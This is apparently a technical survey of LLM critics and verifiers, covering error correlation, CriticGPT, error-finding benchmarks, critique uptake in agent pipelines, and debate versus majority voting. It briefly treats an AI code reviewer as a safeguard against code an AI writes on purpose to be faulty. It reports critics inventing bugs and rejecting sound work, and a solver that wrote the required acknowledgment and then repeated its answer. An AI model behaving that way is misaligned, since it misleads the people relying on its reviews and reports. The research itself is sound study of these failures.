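Suppose the critic also gets half of the solver's missed questions wrong. With s at 1/3, it detects 83% of the solver's errors, and with s at 0.6 it detects 70%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An s of 0.87 would reduce detection to about 57%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a critic with the right answer was almost always available, but nobody would have known in advance which model to trust.

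The formula leaves out false alarms. This critic raises one whenever it incorrectly answers a question that the solver got right. A copy of the solver tends to raise fewer false alarms than a very different model, because it disagrees with the solver less often overall.

Some shared errors come from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. In a few cases, all or nearly all the models picked the same option because the question was flawed. Such questions make the measured correlations between models' errors somewhat higher than the true ones, but they can't explain agreement between pairs of models across whole leaderboards.

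*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a verifier from another model family often helped more than one from the solver's family, and considerably more than the solver checking itself. Verification helped less when the solver's and verifier's solutions were more alike. Stronger models were better at checking other families' solutions but worse at checking their own.

### Different, stronger and weaker critics

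*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 pieces, according to the run logs. The table shows the average review. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of objections that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | Errors found | Objections matching an error | F1 |
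|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Asking the same model to look again in the same conversation was the worst option in the table, and the only one that differed significantly from asking Claude in a new session. But the new session brought little improvement over the original one.

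Two reviewers from different companies, Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4, together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of the 145 errors where a comparison was possible, while the mixed pair found 82. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews might therefore come mostly from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer here.

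Song acknowledges that a program matched objections to errors and that nobody checked the matches by hand. The program also counted objections to real defects as false if the defects had not been planted, and it compared Claude's reviews with Korean keywords, although many of them were in English. With these caveats, Claude scored higher on code that it had written (an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt), and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%).

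A stronger critic has a clear advantage when it can solve a problem that the solver can't. The usual reason for not making it the solver is that a short review can take fewer tokens than a full solution. A weaker critic can underrate a solver that is better than itself. As Kim and colleagues point out, a judge that compares answers with its own can't give credit for a right answer to a question that it gets wrong.

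Weak critics can still help if the solver doesn't have to follow their advice. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a critic that scored 40.0% on two years of a mathematics competition raised a solver's score from 71.7% to 75.0%. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the gain is equivalent to two problems out of 60.

The danger is greater when the critic steers the work. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) describes a search for a good prediction model guided by Llama-3.1-8B. The search began with a model that scored 0.930, where guessing scores 0.5. In every round, the critic acknowledged that this type of model had performed well but proposed something worse than the starting point, eventually reaching 0.651. The final result was unharmed because the search kept the best model it had found. Any loop that can score its attempts should also keep the best one.

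### CriticGPT, an early trained critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic on these rankings. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them.

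CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

However, the models invented far more bugs than people did, and the models that invented more also caught more real ones. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking the one with the highest total of a quality score and a bonus for each passage it criticized. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more false claims. They didn't know which setting would be best in practice.

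People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer problems. They often deleted the critic's comments and seldom added their own. In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without a critique, a second rater judged these answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic was finding real problems, but readers did not consider most of its reports serious.

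These tests used short pieces of code without the rest of the program, whereas OpenAI's later code reviewer works on whole projects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, present it as one of several safeguards against faulty code that an AI system writes, accidentally or on purpose. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reported that it reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that giving it access to the whole repository helps much more than showing it only the changed lines. The reviewer and the code writer are part of the same Codex model. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive, but that figure doesn't measure how many bugs it missed.

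### How a critic finds the error

Critics often miss errors because they check a solution within the solver's framing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied critics of solutions to ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. In 85% to 100% of the cases where a critic endorsed a wrong solution, it had accepted the solver's framing instead of testing the rule. A good checking procedure makes it harder for the critic to skip that test.

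The critic judges each step separately and has to say what in the question or the earlier steps justifies it. In the duck-egg solution, the critic would have to say what the 48 in the first step refers to, but it doesn't refer to anything in the story.

A critic that names the first wrong step tells the solver where to restart. Later steps may inherit that error, so a list of every wrong step can hide the one that matters. Naming the first wrong step is also harder than judging the solution as a whole, because the critic has to locate the error and can't rely on a vague suspicion.

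In **independent recomputation**, the critic solves the problem before it sees the solver's answer, so a persuasive trace can't mislead it. This method works less well when the critic and solver tend to make the same errors, and much less well when the critic is a copy of the solver. Jin and colleagues had their vision models retry cases they had gotten wrong, without showing them the earlier answer, and 79% of the time the new answer repeated or matched the original error. By the formula above, comparing the two answers would detect only 21% of errors.

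Jin and colleagues developed a narrower check for answers that the model has already accepted. The model solves the problem again, and any difference between the two answers becomes a specific question about the image, such as which side an abnormality is on. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without seeing either answer, and its observation determines which one to keep. An early version caught 23.9% of wrongly accepted answers but overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The check is most useful where errors are common, as the formula in the first section shows.

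If several agents have solved the same problem, a critic can focus on where their reasoning splits. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merge similar steps from different traces into a tree. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps along each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. On GSM8K questions where most agents were wrong but at least one was right, the system recovered the correct answer 65% of the time. The agents were small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), and the auditor was specially trained to resist the majority.

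**Running code and other tools.** A tool can settle a question even when the solver and critic share a misconception about it. In one of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a function should open only files inside the directory /safedir, and it checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT objected that a directory with a similar name would also pass. A critic that can run Python could call the function on /safedir2/notes.txt and attach the result. The solver could then repeat the test instead of judging whether the objection sounds right. A calculator or a search engine can help in the same way, as long as the critic chooses a test that bears on the doubtful step. A critic that ran only the solver's own tests would miss the errors the solver didn't think to test for.

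### Benchmarks of error-finding

In ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, a critic reads a mathematical solution and must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. *GPRM* (2026) notes that the ProcessBench score covers both finding errors and recognizing correct work. In PRMBench, the critic must judge every step. In Agent Error Bench, it must identify which step caused an agent's run to fail and which part of the agent was responsible. In CriticBench, another 2024 benchmark, stronger models were better at criticizing weaker ones, but Song notes that weaker models sometimes did better at criticizing themselves.

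Solvers have since become much better, which makes their errors harder to find. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for an open-ended argument such as a proof. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. The table gives scores for some of the 29 critics tested. Each score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct work and accuracy on faulty work, so a critic that approves everything gets zero.

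| Critic | First wrong step | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 18.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specifically to score steps, scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here. Weak critics failed mainly by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the faulty ones, so its low false-alarm rate is misleading without its miss rate. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

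*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps taken by agents that use tools. Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on judged 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 65.8% of the time. With thinking off, it identified the first error 55.0% of the time. On this evidence it is worth letting a critic reason before it gives a verdict.

In all of these benchmarks, the critic is told to look for errors, and models do much worse when they aren't told to. In *MMPCBench* (2026), models raised no objection to about two thirds of requests that contained an error. *RPCBench* (2026) found that models noticed about half of the false premises in requests for recommendations, and could usually locate the ones they noticed. Both tests concern flawed requests, not another agent's reasoning, but they suggest that an agent won't reliably act as a critic unless it is told to.

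### Critics that object to sound work

Those instructions can easily make a model overcorrect. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) added a short instruction to watch for trick questions to eight existing methods, and all eight got worse. Self-Refine's result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell by 76%. The instruction applied to every question, and the models changed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

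A separate critic can be just as indiscriminate. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic that didn't know the correct answers judged 195 solutions with right answers and 195 with wrong ones. It rejected all the wrong ones, but also 181 of the right ones, almost always with high confidence. Some of those rejections were probably fair, because a right answer can rest on a bad argument, and about 12% of the rejections involved details that the text left unclear. But the critic was almost useless for deciding which answers to change, because only 52% of the solutions it rejected had wrong answers, compared with 50% of all the solutions it judged.

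A critic from another family can also object to something correct because it doesn't know about it. Song classified 187 of 1,995 false objections by the outside reviewers as caused by the reviewer's own training, and 136 of these claimed that some real feature or tool didn't exist. A critic with older training data will make this mistake when the solver knows about newer software. Looking up the documentation would settle many of these cases.

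It therefore makes sense to check a critic's objections before the solver sees them. Suppose critics raise 40 objections, of which 10 are correct, and a checker keeps nine of the correct ones and nine of the 30 false ones. Precision doubles from 25% to 50%, though the checker discards one correct objection. Critics can then raise objections they are unsure of without sending all of them to the solver. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses such a check, called meta-verification, to reduce how often its proof verifier reports nonexistent problems.

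An objection is easier to check if it includes evidence. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), critics must supply a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction, and an objection counts only if a verifier upholds it on that evidence. Critics may also object that a question is ambiguous or that a crucial step is missing. Most systems should require evidence, because a critic that invents a bug can rarely produce a failing test for it.

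Severity ratings are a less reliable filter. In Song's experiment, outside reviewers labeled 70% of their correct objections as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system for open mathematical problems, reports a case where a critic accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim. GPT-5.5 Pro later reviewed the proof and partly identified the weak point, but recommended only minor revisions, so a filter that dropped minor objections would have let the proof through again. On another problem, a critic that remembered the earlier discussion accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a critic with a fresh context rejected them all. But on a third, a critic rejected, at every stage, a proof that human referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

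## Getting a correct critique acted on

After a critic makes a correct objection, the solver still has to change its answer, and the new answer has to be right. How often this happens depends partly on how the system delivers and uses the feedback. A short verdict gives the solver little to work with, and a detailed correction is no use if the system can submit the old answer anyway.

### What the critic sends

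In the duck-egg problem, the solver multiplied the 16 eggs by the three that the woman eats and arrived at $82. A critic could respond in any of these ways:

| Feedback | Example | What the solver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The answer is wrong. | Find the error and fix it |
| Score | 2 out of 10 | Find the error and fix it |
| Located error | The first wrong step is 16 × 3 = 48. | Work out what is wrong with the step |
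| Explanation | She eats three eggs, so subtract them. | Redo the calculation |
| Corrected step | 16 − 3 = 13 | Continue from there |
| Change to a shared draft | The group's answer is now $18. Approve or object. | Check the new answer |

A score gives the solver little more information than a verdict does, but it can help the system choose which attempt to keep. The forms of feedback lower in the table leave less work for the solver, but they are riskier when the critic is wrong because the solver may copy a bad correction without checking it.

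Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, measured how much it helps to explain an error rather than only say that the answer is wrong. A solver had up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer it received a bare statement that the answer was wrong, an explanation by its own model, or an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini. Both explainers could see the correct answer, and a filter masked that answer if it appeared in their explanations. Only wrong answers were returned to the solver, so no correct answer was called wrong and accuracy could not fall.

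Adding explanations to the verdicts helped a lot. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 22 with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations and 14 with verdicts alone. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5% with explanations and 85.9% with verdicts alone.

But every solver stopped short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. On the competition problems, even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 points below that level, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. Jiang and colleagues examined the remaining errors and found that the usual cause was the solver's failure to use clear, accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, solvers often repeated one or two options that had already been marked wrong. With four options, eliminating each wrong answer would have led to the right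 one by the fourth attempt. Discarding repeated answers and making the solver's output more random both helped, but neither closed the gap. These solvers date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may use feedback better.

A solver can also follow the feedback and still fail because it breaks something that was right. *Seq@K* (2026) tracked revisions over several attempts and found that this happened in many of the revisions that addressed every point of the feedback. Other revisions changed the wrong thing. In one example, the model should have declined an off-topic question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, but it failed the same requirement five times in a row because its revisions changed content that the feedback had not questioned. The critic should therefore check the whole answer after a revision, not only the part it objected to.

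Some revisions would have improved the answer even without a critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's feedback, and a gpt-oss model scored 54.7% with feedback and 48.5% without it. Measuring whether a solver uses critiques requires this kind of control, since a changed answer doesn't prove that the solver used the critique.

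### Interrupting an agent during its work

If a critic waits for the final answer, the solver may already have built a lot of work on an early mistake. An earlier message could prevent that, but it could also derail a run that was going well.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They took 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, and restarted each run from every step except the last, each time inserting a message and letting the agent finish the task. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The agents worked in AppWorld, where they write code to operate simulated apps; ALFWorld, where they do household tasks in a text environment; and WebShop, a simulated store.

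They tried four types of message at every step. They then trained a monitor for each type to decide, from the agent's uncertainty at each step, whether and where to send a single message. The table shows Gemma's gains in percentage points. The first figure is for a monitor that reads the finished run and goes back to a step, and the second is for one that intervenes while the agent is working.

| Message | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
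|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance based on past failures | +4.5 / +4.6 | +10.7 / +8.1 | +5.5 / +5.8 |
| Critique with a corrected next step | +2.2 / +0.2 | +5.6 / +2.7 | +5.1 / +4.2 |
| Next action chosen by a stronger model | +1.9 / +1.5 | +5.5 / +3.1 | +4.6 / +3.7 |
| Reflection by the agent's own model | +0.8 / +1.0 | +8.0 / +1.8 | +2.6 / +0.2 |

The most successful message came from an advisor that ran on the agent's own model and had a note on mistakes the agent had made in other tasks. The advisor diagnosed the current problem, suggested up to three actions, and gave the agent the note for the rest of the task. The critic could inspect a copy of the environment but had no such note. The advisor's message may therefore have worked best more because of what the advisor knew than because of how it was worded. The stronger model's action helped surprisingly little, although the agent had to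 execute it exactly as written.

Part of these gains came from rerunning the task. The monitor that went back to an earlier step and gave guidance raised Gemma's ALFWorld success rate from 74.5% to 85.2%. When Li and colleagues subtracted the effect of restarting from the same steps without a message, 5.0 of the 10.7 points remained for Gemma and 17.3 of about 26 for Qwen.

On AppWorld, the messages also harmed runs that would have succeeded without them. Every type of message lowered these runs' average score when sent at a random step, and the worst type lowered it by 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Sending guidance in every run, at a step chosen from training data, reduced Qwen's overall result on AppWorld by 9.9 points. The monitor avoided most of this damage by capping the share of successful runs it could interrupt, usually at between 5% and 30%.

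The best time to intervene was often before the error. In runs that a message could rescue, a judge usually placed the first error in the last third, but messages helped most in the middle. Messages at steps judged wrong helped less than messages at steps judged right. This qualifies the previous section's advice to locate the first wrong step. That step is a natural place to restart a written proof, but an agent that uses tools may need help well before it makes a visible mistake.

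Going back after the run was clearly better only on ALFWorld, where Qwen reached 78.4% with guidance, compared with 71.1% when the monitor intervened during the run. On AppWorld the two approaches were almost equal. Intervening during the run also avoids finishing a run that the system would then discard.

Another advantage of checking early in a chain of agents is that later agents can still act on the result. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) put wrong values into a pipeline of four agents and used programs to catch them. When the programs checked after every handoff, 54.0% of the errors were corrected. When they checked after the last agent, 26.3% were corrected, about the same as with no checks, which was almost inevitable because no agent was left to make a correction. The results of the early checks are more informative. They caught 266 values with only one false alarm, but in 87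 of these cases the next agent dropped the wrong value without putting in the correct one. The study suggests writing the correct value directly into the next agent's context.

### A separate reviewer compared with a shared discussion

*Precise but Uncoupled* provides the most detailed evidence on whether agents act on correct critiques. In it, Yang and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory compared four protocols on 4,181 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark that sorts problems into ten tiers of difficulty. Every agent was a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Another copy checked each submitted answer against the reference answer.

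The simplest protocol allowed a single attempt. The second gave one agent up to three attempts, with a hint from the evaluator after each failure.

The third was a pipeline in which a planner broke the problem down, an executor wrote a solution, and a reviewer either approved it or sent it back to the planner or the executor with a critique. The pipeline allowed up to three submissions, with two rounds of this before each. The critique arrived in a separate advice field, and the executor could read it and still keep its answer.

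The fourth was a discussion among three peers, which the study calls broadcast. In each turn, the peers reported their confidence, and the system used this to choose who spoke. Once the group had a draft answer, each peer could approve it, reject it or propose a revision. The group could submit only an answer that all three had approved, and it also had up to three submissions.

| Protocol | Right on first submission | Right in the end |
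|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% |
| Pipeline with a separate reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% |
| Shared discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% |

The single agent had no critic and still gained 21 points from retries, so the first column better shows what the other agents contributed. The shared discussion led because more of its first submissions succeeded. When its first submission failed, its second succeeded 37.2% of the time, nearly the same as the single agent's 37.0%. The pipeline's rate was 32.4%.

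On the two easiest tiers, adding agents raised the final pass rate by at most about two percentage points over the single agent with retries. On tiers 6 to 9, the pipeline added about 10 to 16 points and the shared discussion about 14 to 20. On tier 7, for example, the single agent solved 61% of the problems, the pipeline 77% and the shared discussion 81%.

When the pipeline's reviewer flagged a draft, the draft was wrong 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for peers in the shared discussion. The reviewer caught 75% of wrong drafts, while the peers caught 87%. But the reviewer's correct objections changed the next draft only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the shared discussion, and led to a right answer only 5.1% of the time, compared with 28.6%.

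The published rates make it possible to estimate what happened to all the flagged drafts:

| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged | 5,253 | 5,214 |
| … changed | 1,766 | 4,876 |
| … repaired | about 270 | about 1,490 |
| Right drafts flagged | about 850 | about 2,880 |
| … wrong after the review | about 70 | about 840 |

Low uptake explains only part of the difference in repairs. When the pipeline did change a flagged wrong draft, the new answer was right 15.1% of the time, compared with 30.6% in the shared discussion. If the pipeline had changed as many drafts as the shared discussion did but kept its own success rate, it would have repaired about 14% of the wrong ones, half as many as the shared discussion repaired.

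The pipeline's first drafts were also worse. The reported rates imply that about 64% of them were wrong, compared with about 41% in the shared discussion, though the pipeline's figures include more retries on hard problems. From first draft to submission, review improved accuracy by similar amounts, 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the shared discussion, because the pipeline had more errors to fix. Much of the shared discussion's lead therefore probably came from better first drafts.

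Two examples from the study show how a critique can be ignored in one protocol and acted on in the other. In the pipeline example, the problem asked for the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence from growing without limit. The executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2^−2019), but the pipeline submitted 1 anyway. Adopting the reviewer's proposal would still have given a wrong answer, because the correct value was 1 + 2^−2020, which is very slightly larger.

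In the shared discussion, the group had to find every possible result of repeatedly pairing the numbers from 1 to 1,024 and replacing each pair with its difference. The draft listed the even numbers up to 1,024, which can't be right because no difference between these numbers exceeds 1,023. A peer changed the upper limit to 1,022, the system replaced the draft, and the group approved and submitted the correct version. The same peer had given this answer in the first poll, before any critique, so the group may have benefited as much from having several independent attempts as from critique.

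### Attempts to raise uptake in the pipeline

Yang and colleagues also tested two ways of making the pipeline more responsive, on all 4,181 problems. In one, the solver had to begin its reply by acknowledging the reviewer's point. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and uptake of correct critiques fell from 33.6% to 17.5% according to the main text, or to 20.0% according to an appendix. The share of wrong drafts that the pipeline left unchanged rose from 48.8% to 79.2%. The solver could apparently satisfy the new rule by writing the acknowledgment and then repeating its answer.

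The other variant put the critique into the solver's working context, next to the current draft. Accuracy reached 86.3%, about 46 more problems than the original pipeline solved. But uptake was only 22.7% according to the main text, or 24.7% according to the appendix, which is higher than with forced acknowledgment but lower than in the original pipeline. Yang and colleagues suggest this variant solved some problems earlier, so its later critiques concerned a different set of drafts. That is possible, but then the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that visible critiques work better because solvers follow them more often.

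More rounds of review had about the same benefit. When the pipeline could review each attempt more deeply, it averaged 2.1 rounds instead of 1.2, and its accuracy also reached 86.3%. But the share of false alarms that turned a right answer into a wrong one rose from 8% to 18%.

The ranking of the four protocols changed when Yang and colleagues ran them on 835 of the problems with a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and kept gpt-oss-120b as the evaluator.

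| Gemma 3 27B | Right in the end | Reviewer precision | Uptake | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 42.6% | – | – | – |
| Single agent with retries | 60.5% | – | – | – |
| Pipeline with a separate reviewer | 65.6% | 88.1% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| Shared discussion | 58.7% | 72.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |

The shared discussion again had the less precise reviewers and much higher uptake, but this time it did worse than one agent answering once. Its first submissions were right only 38.3% of the time. So high uptake doesn't guarantee accurate answers, and a weaker model may do better with the pipeline.

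The main experiment can't isolate the effect of the feedback channel because the two protocols differ in almost everything else, including prompts, memory, number of rounds and who has to approve the answer. The reviewer also had instructions not to approve a draft while its advice field contained a failed verdict, which may have raised its measured precision. Every protocol except the single attempt could retry after an evaluator with the reference answer rejected a submission, but real systems often have no such evaluator.

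The study also doesn't include a majority vote, in the main comparison or the appendices. The shared discussion generated about 616,000 tokens per problem, enough for 33 single attempts. Without a vote among 33 independent answers, nobody can tell how much of the discussion's lead came from critique and how much from the extra computation.

### Responding to critics without obeying them

The pipeline ignored many correct critiques, but it was also less likely than the shared discussion to be misled by incorrect ones. When its reviewer flagged a right answer, the answer was still right after the review 92% of the time, compared with 71% in the shared discussion. In the shared discussion, a false alarm changed the next draft about 65% of the time, so the group must have changed many of these drafts back.

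This resistance was valuable even though the pipeline's reviewer was usually right. Suppose the solver had changed its answer after every flag and succeeded as often as it did when it chose to change. It would have repaired about 790 wrong drafts and could have spoiled all 850 or so right ones. In that case, a reviewer with 86% precision would have made the results slightly worse, because a solver usually replaces a wrong answer to a hard problem with another wrong one, and changing a right answer cannot help.

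*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) measured the harm caused when agents defer too much. In its experiments, an agent had enough evidence to answer correctly but also received a message from an earlier agent in the chain. Wrong messages overrode up to 32% of the correct answers. In 94% of the audited cases, the agent switched to the specific wrong answer in the message.

Ideally, a solver would follow correct critiques and resist false ones, and Tanveer's pilot on 100 olympiad problems suggests this is at least partly achievable. The solver, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, received its own solution together with the critique and could revise once. When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from a different family, reviewed the solutions, it flagged 27 wrong answers. The solver changed 24 of these and corrected 12. The reviewer also flagged one right answer, which the solver kept. Accuracy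 rose from 52% to 64%. In the self-review described in the first section, the same solver corrected only nine answers.

With either reviewer, this solver acted on most of the correct objections and few of the false ones. The separate reviewer in the Argonne pipeline had much less influence, and separating the roles can't be the whole reason. A solver that reworks a problem it understands may simply reach the right answer again. The sample is small, and all the answers were numbers, so it's uncertain whether the same would happen with proofs or code.

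A developer who wants the solver to act on more critiques should therefore first measure how often the critic is right and how often the solver's changes succeed. If many objections are false, the filters described in the previous section are a better remedy than pressing the solver to comply. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, detecting and removing wrong messages recovered part of the lost accuracy. If most objections are right but the solver's new answers are still wrong, a better explanation or a corrected step is more likely to help than another instruction to take the critic seriously.

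## Debate among peers compared with a simple vote

The Argonne experiment didn't compare its shared discussion with a majority vote, so it couldn't show whether the discussion helped. Choi and colleagues made that comparison for peer debate and found that, across seven benchmarks, a vote among five copies of a small model was more accurate on average than a debate among them. The size of this advantage depends heavily on the task, and some evidence suggests that reading the agents' reasoning can work better than counting their answers.

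### How a debate runs

In the usual procedure, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agents are copies of one model and all have the same role.

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The system gives every agent the question again, along with its own last response and the other agents' last responses.
3. Each agent writes a new response.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
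5. The system extracts an answer from each agent's last response and takes the most common one.

The prompt that Choi and colleagues use describes the other responses as opinions and asks the agent to use them "carefully as additional advice". It doesn't ask the agent to look for mistakes. An agent may check its peers' steps, but it may also just switch to the most common answer. So agents can change their answers in a debate without critiquing each other's reasoning.

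Five agents that debate for two rounds write 15 responses, compared with five for a vote. Their prompts are also much longer because each contains up to five earlier responses.

The main variants differ in what an agent reads before it answers again:

| Variant | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | All the responses from the previous round |
| Sparse links | Only some of them, for example those of its two neighbors in a ring |
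| Central agent | One agent combines the responses and writes the updated answer |
| Speaking in turn | What earlier speakers have said in the current round |

Sparse links between agents save tokens and slow the spread of a mistake. A central agent also reduces how much most agents have to read, but its mistakes reach everyone. When agents speak in turn, the last speaker has much more information than the first.

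*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compared debates in which agents spoke in turn with debates in which they spoke simultaneously. Three different models forecast the effect of 20 world events on US core inflation, with five repetitions of each. Agents that spoke in turn referred to one another slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another version, a judge model ranked the agents and silenced the weakest one in the next round. This produced significantly more agreement, though perhaps partly because only two agents were left to disagree. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which version gives better answers.

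### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 arithmetic expressions, 300 GSM8K problems, 272 medical exam questions, 126 formal logic exam questions, and 300 questions each on sentence completion, common sense, and which of two texts is more helpful or harmless. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
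|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Everyone sees everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone sees everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse links, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but no version of it beat the vote on average. Longer debates did worse, and the central agent did worse than an agent working alone.

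For Qwen, the vote's overall lead comes from the arithmetic set, where the vote scored 99%, a single agent 81%, and two rounds of debate 76%. Without arithmetic, debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Debate's lead there is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives a lower formal-logic score for the same debate, which would reduce its average to 72.9%. For Llama, the vote stays about 2.5 points ahead without arithmetic.

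The vote also did better on GSM8K, by 5 points for Qwen and 8 for Llama. On the five multiple-choice benchmarks, debate was about a point ahead for Qwen and about a point behind for Llama. The vote may do better on calculations because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win with only two votes out of five. Multiple-choice questions have only two to five options, so wrong answers coincide more often and the vote loses some of its advantage.

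The results also depend on how a program extracts the answers. Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. When they scored GSM8K with Du and colleagues' extraction method instead, the vote fell from 94.0% to 67.0% and debate fell from 88.7% to 75.3%, which put debate ahead. This is a good reason to be cautious about older reports that debate beats voting, including the four-point lead on GSM8K described in the first section.

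Larger models gave similar results on fewer benchmarks. With five copies of Qwen2.5-32B, two rounds of debate scored within half a point of the vote on both benchmarks tested. With three GPT-4 agents, debate scored within about a point of the vote on all four. Giving the small Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, put debate ahead on the medical questions by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions. On GSM8K, a similar mixture of roles left debate 13 points behind the vote.

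Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, compared debate with a simple vote using three newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had been trained to reason by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but not to debate. Five copies of each model voted, debated for one round and voted again. Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, the second vote scored 0.8 points higher than the first for one model, 0.1 higher for another and 0.6 lower for the third. The changes were larger on some individual sets. Debate raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3 points on problems from the 2023 AMC, a school competition, and lowered it by nearly 4 on MATH500, a broader set of problems that were mostly easy for it.

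Differences of one or two percentage points are hard to interpret in these experiments. When Liu and colleagues tested sparse links with the same 4-billion-parameter model, the vote before any debate averaged 50.9%, compared with 52.8% in the main experiment. The agents had not yet read anything from one another, so the links could not have caused this difference.

Yang and colleagues found debate slightly ahead of a vote in a University of Southern California study that tested their method of auditing reasoning trees. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, independent attempts combined by a vote scored 93.0%, and debate followed by a vote scored 93.6%. Choi and colleagues report a similar vote score for the same model, 94.0%, but their debate scored five points lower. The outcome therefore seems to depend a lot on how a team sets up its debate. Developers who want to know whether debate helps have to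 test their own system against a vote.

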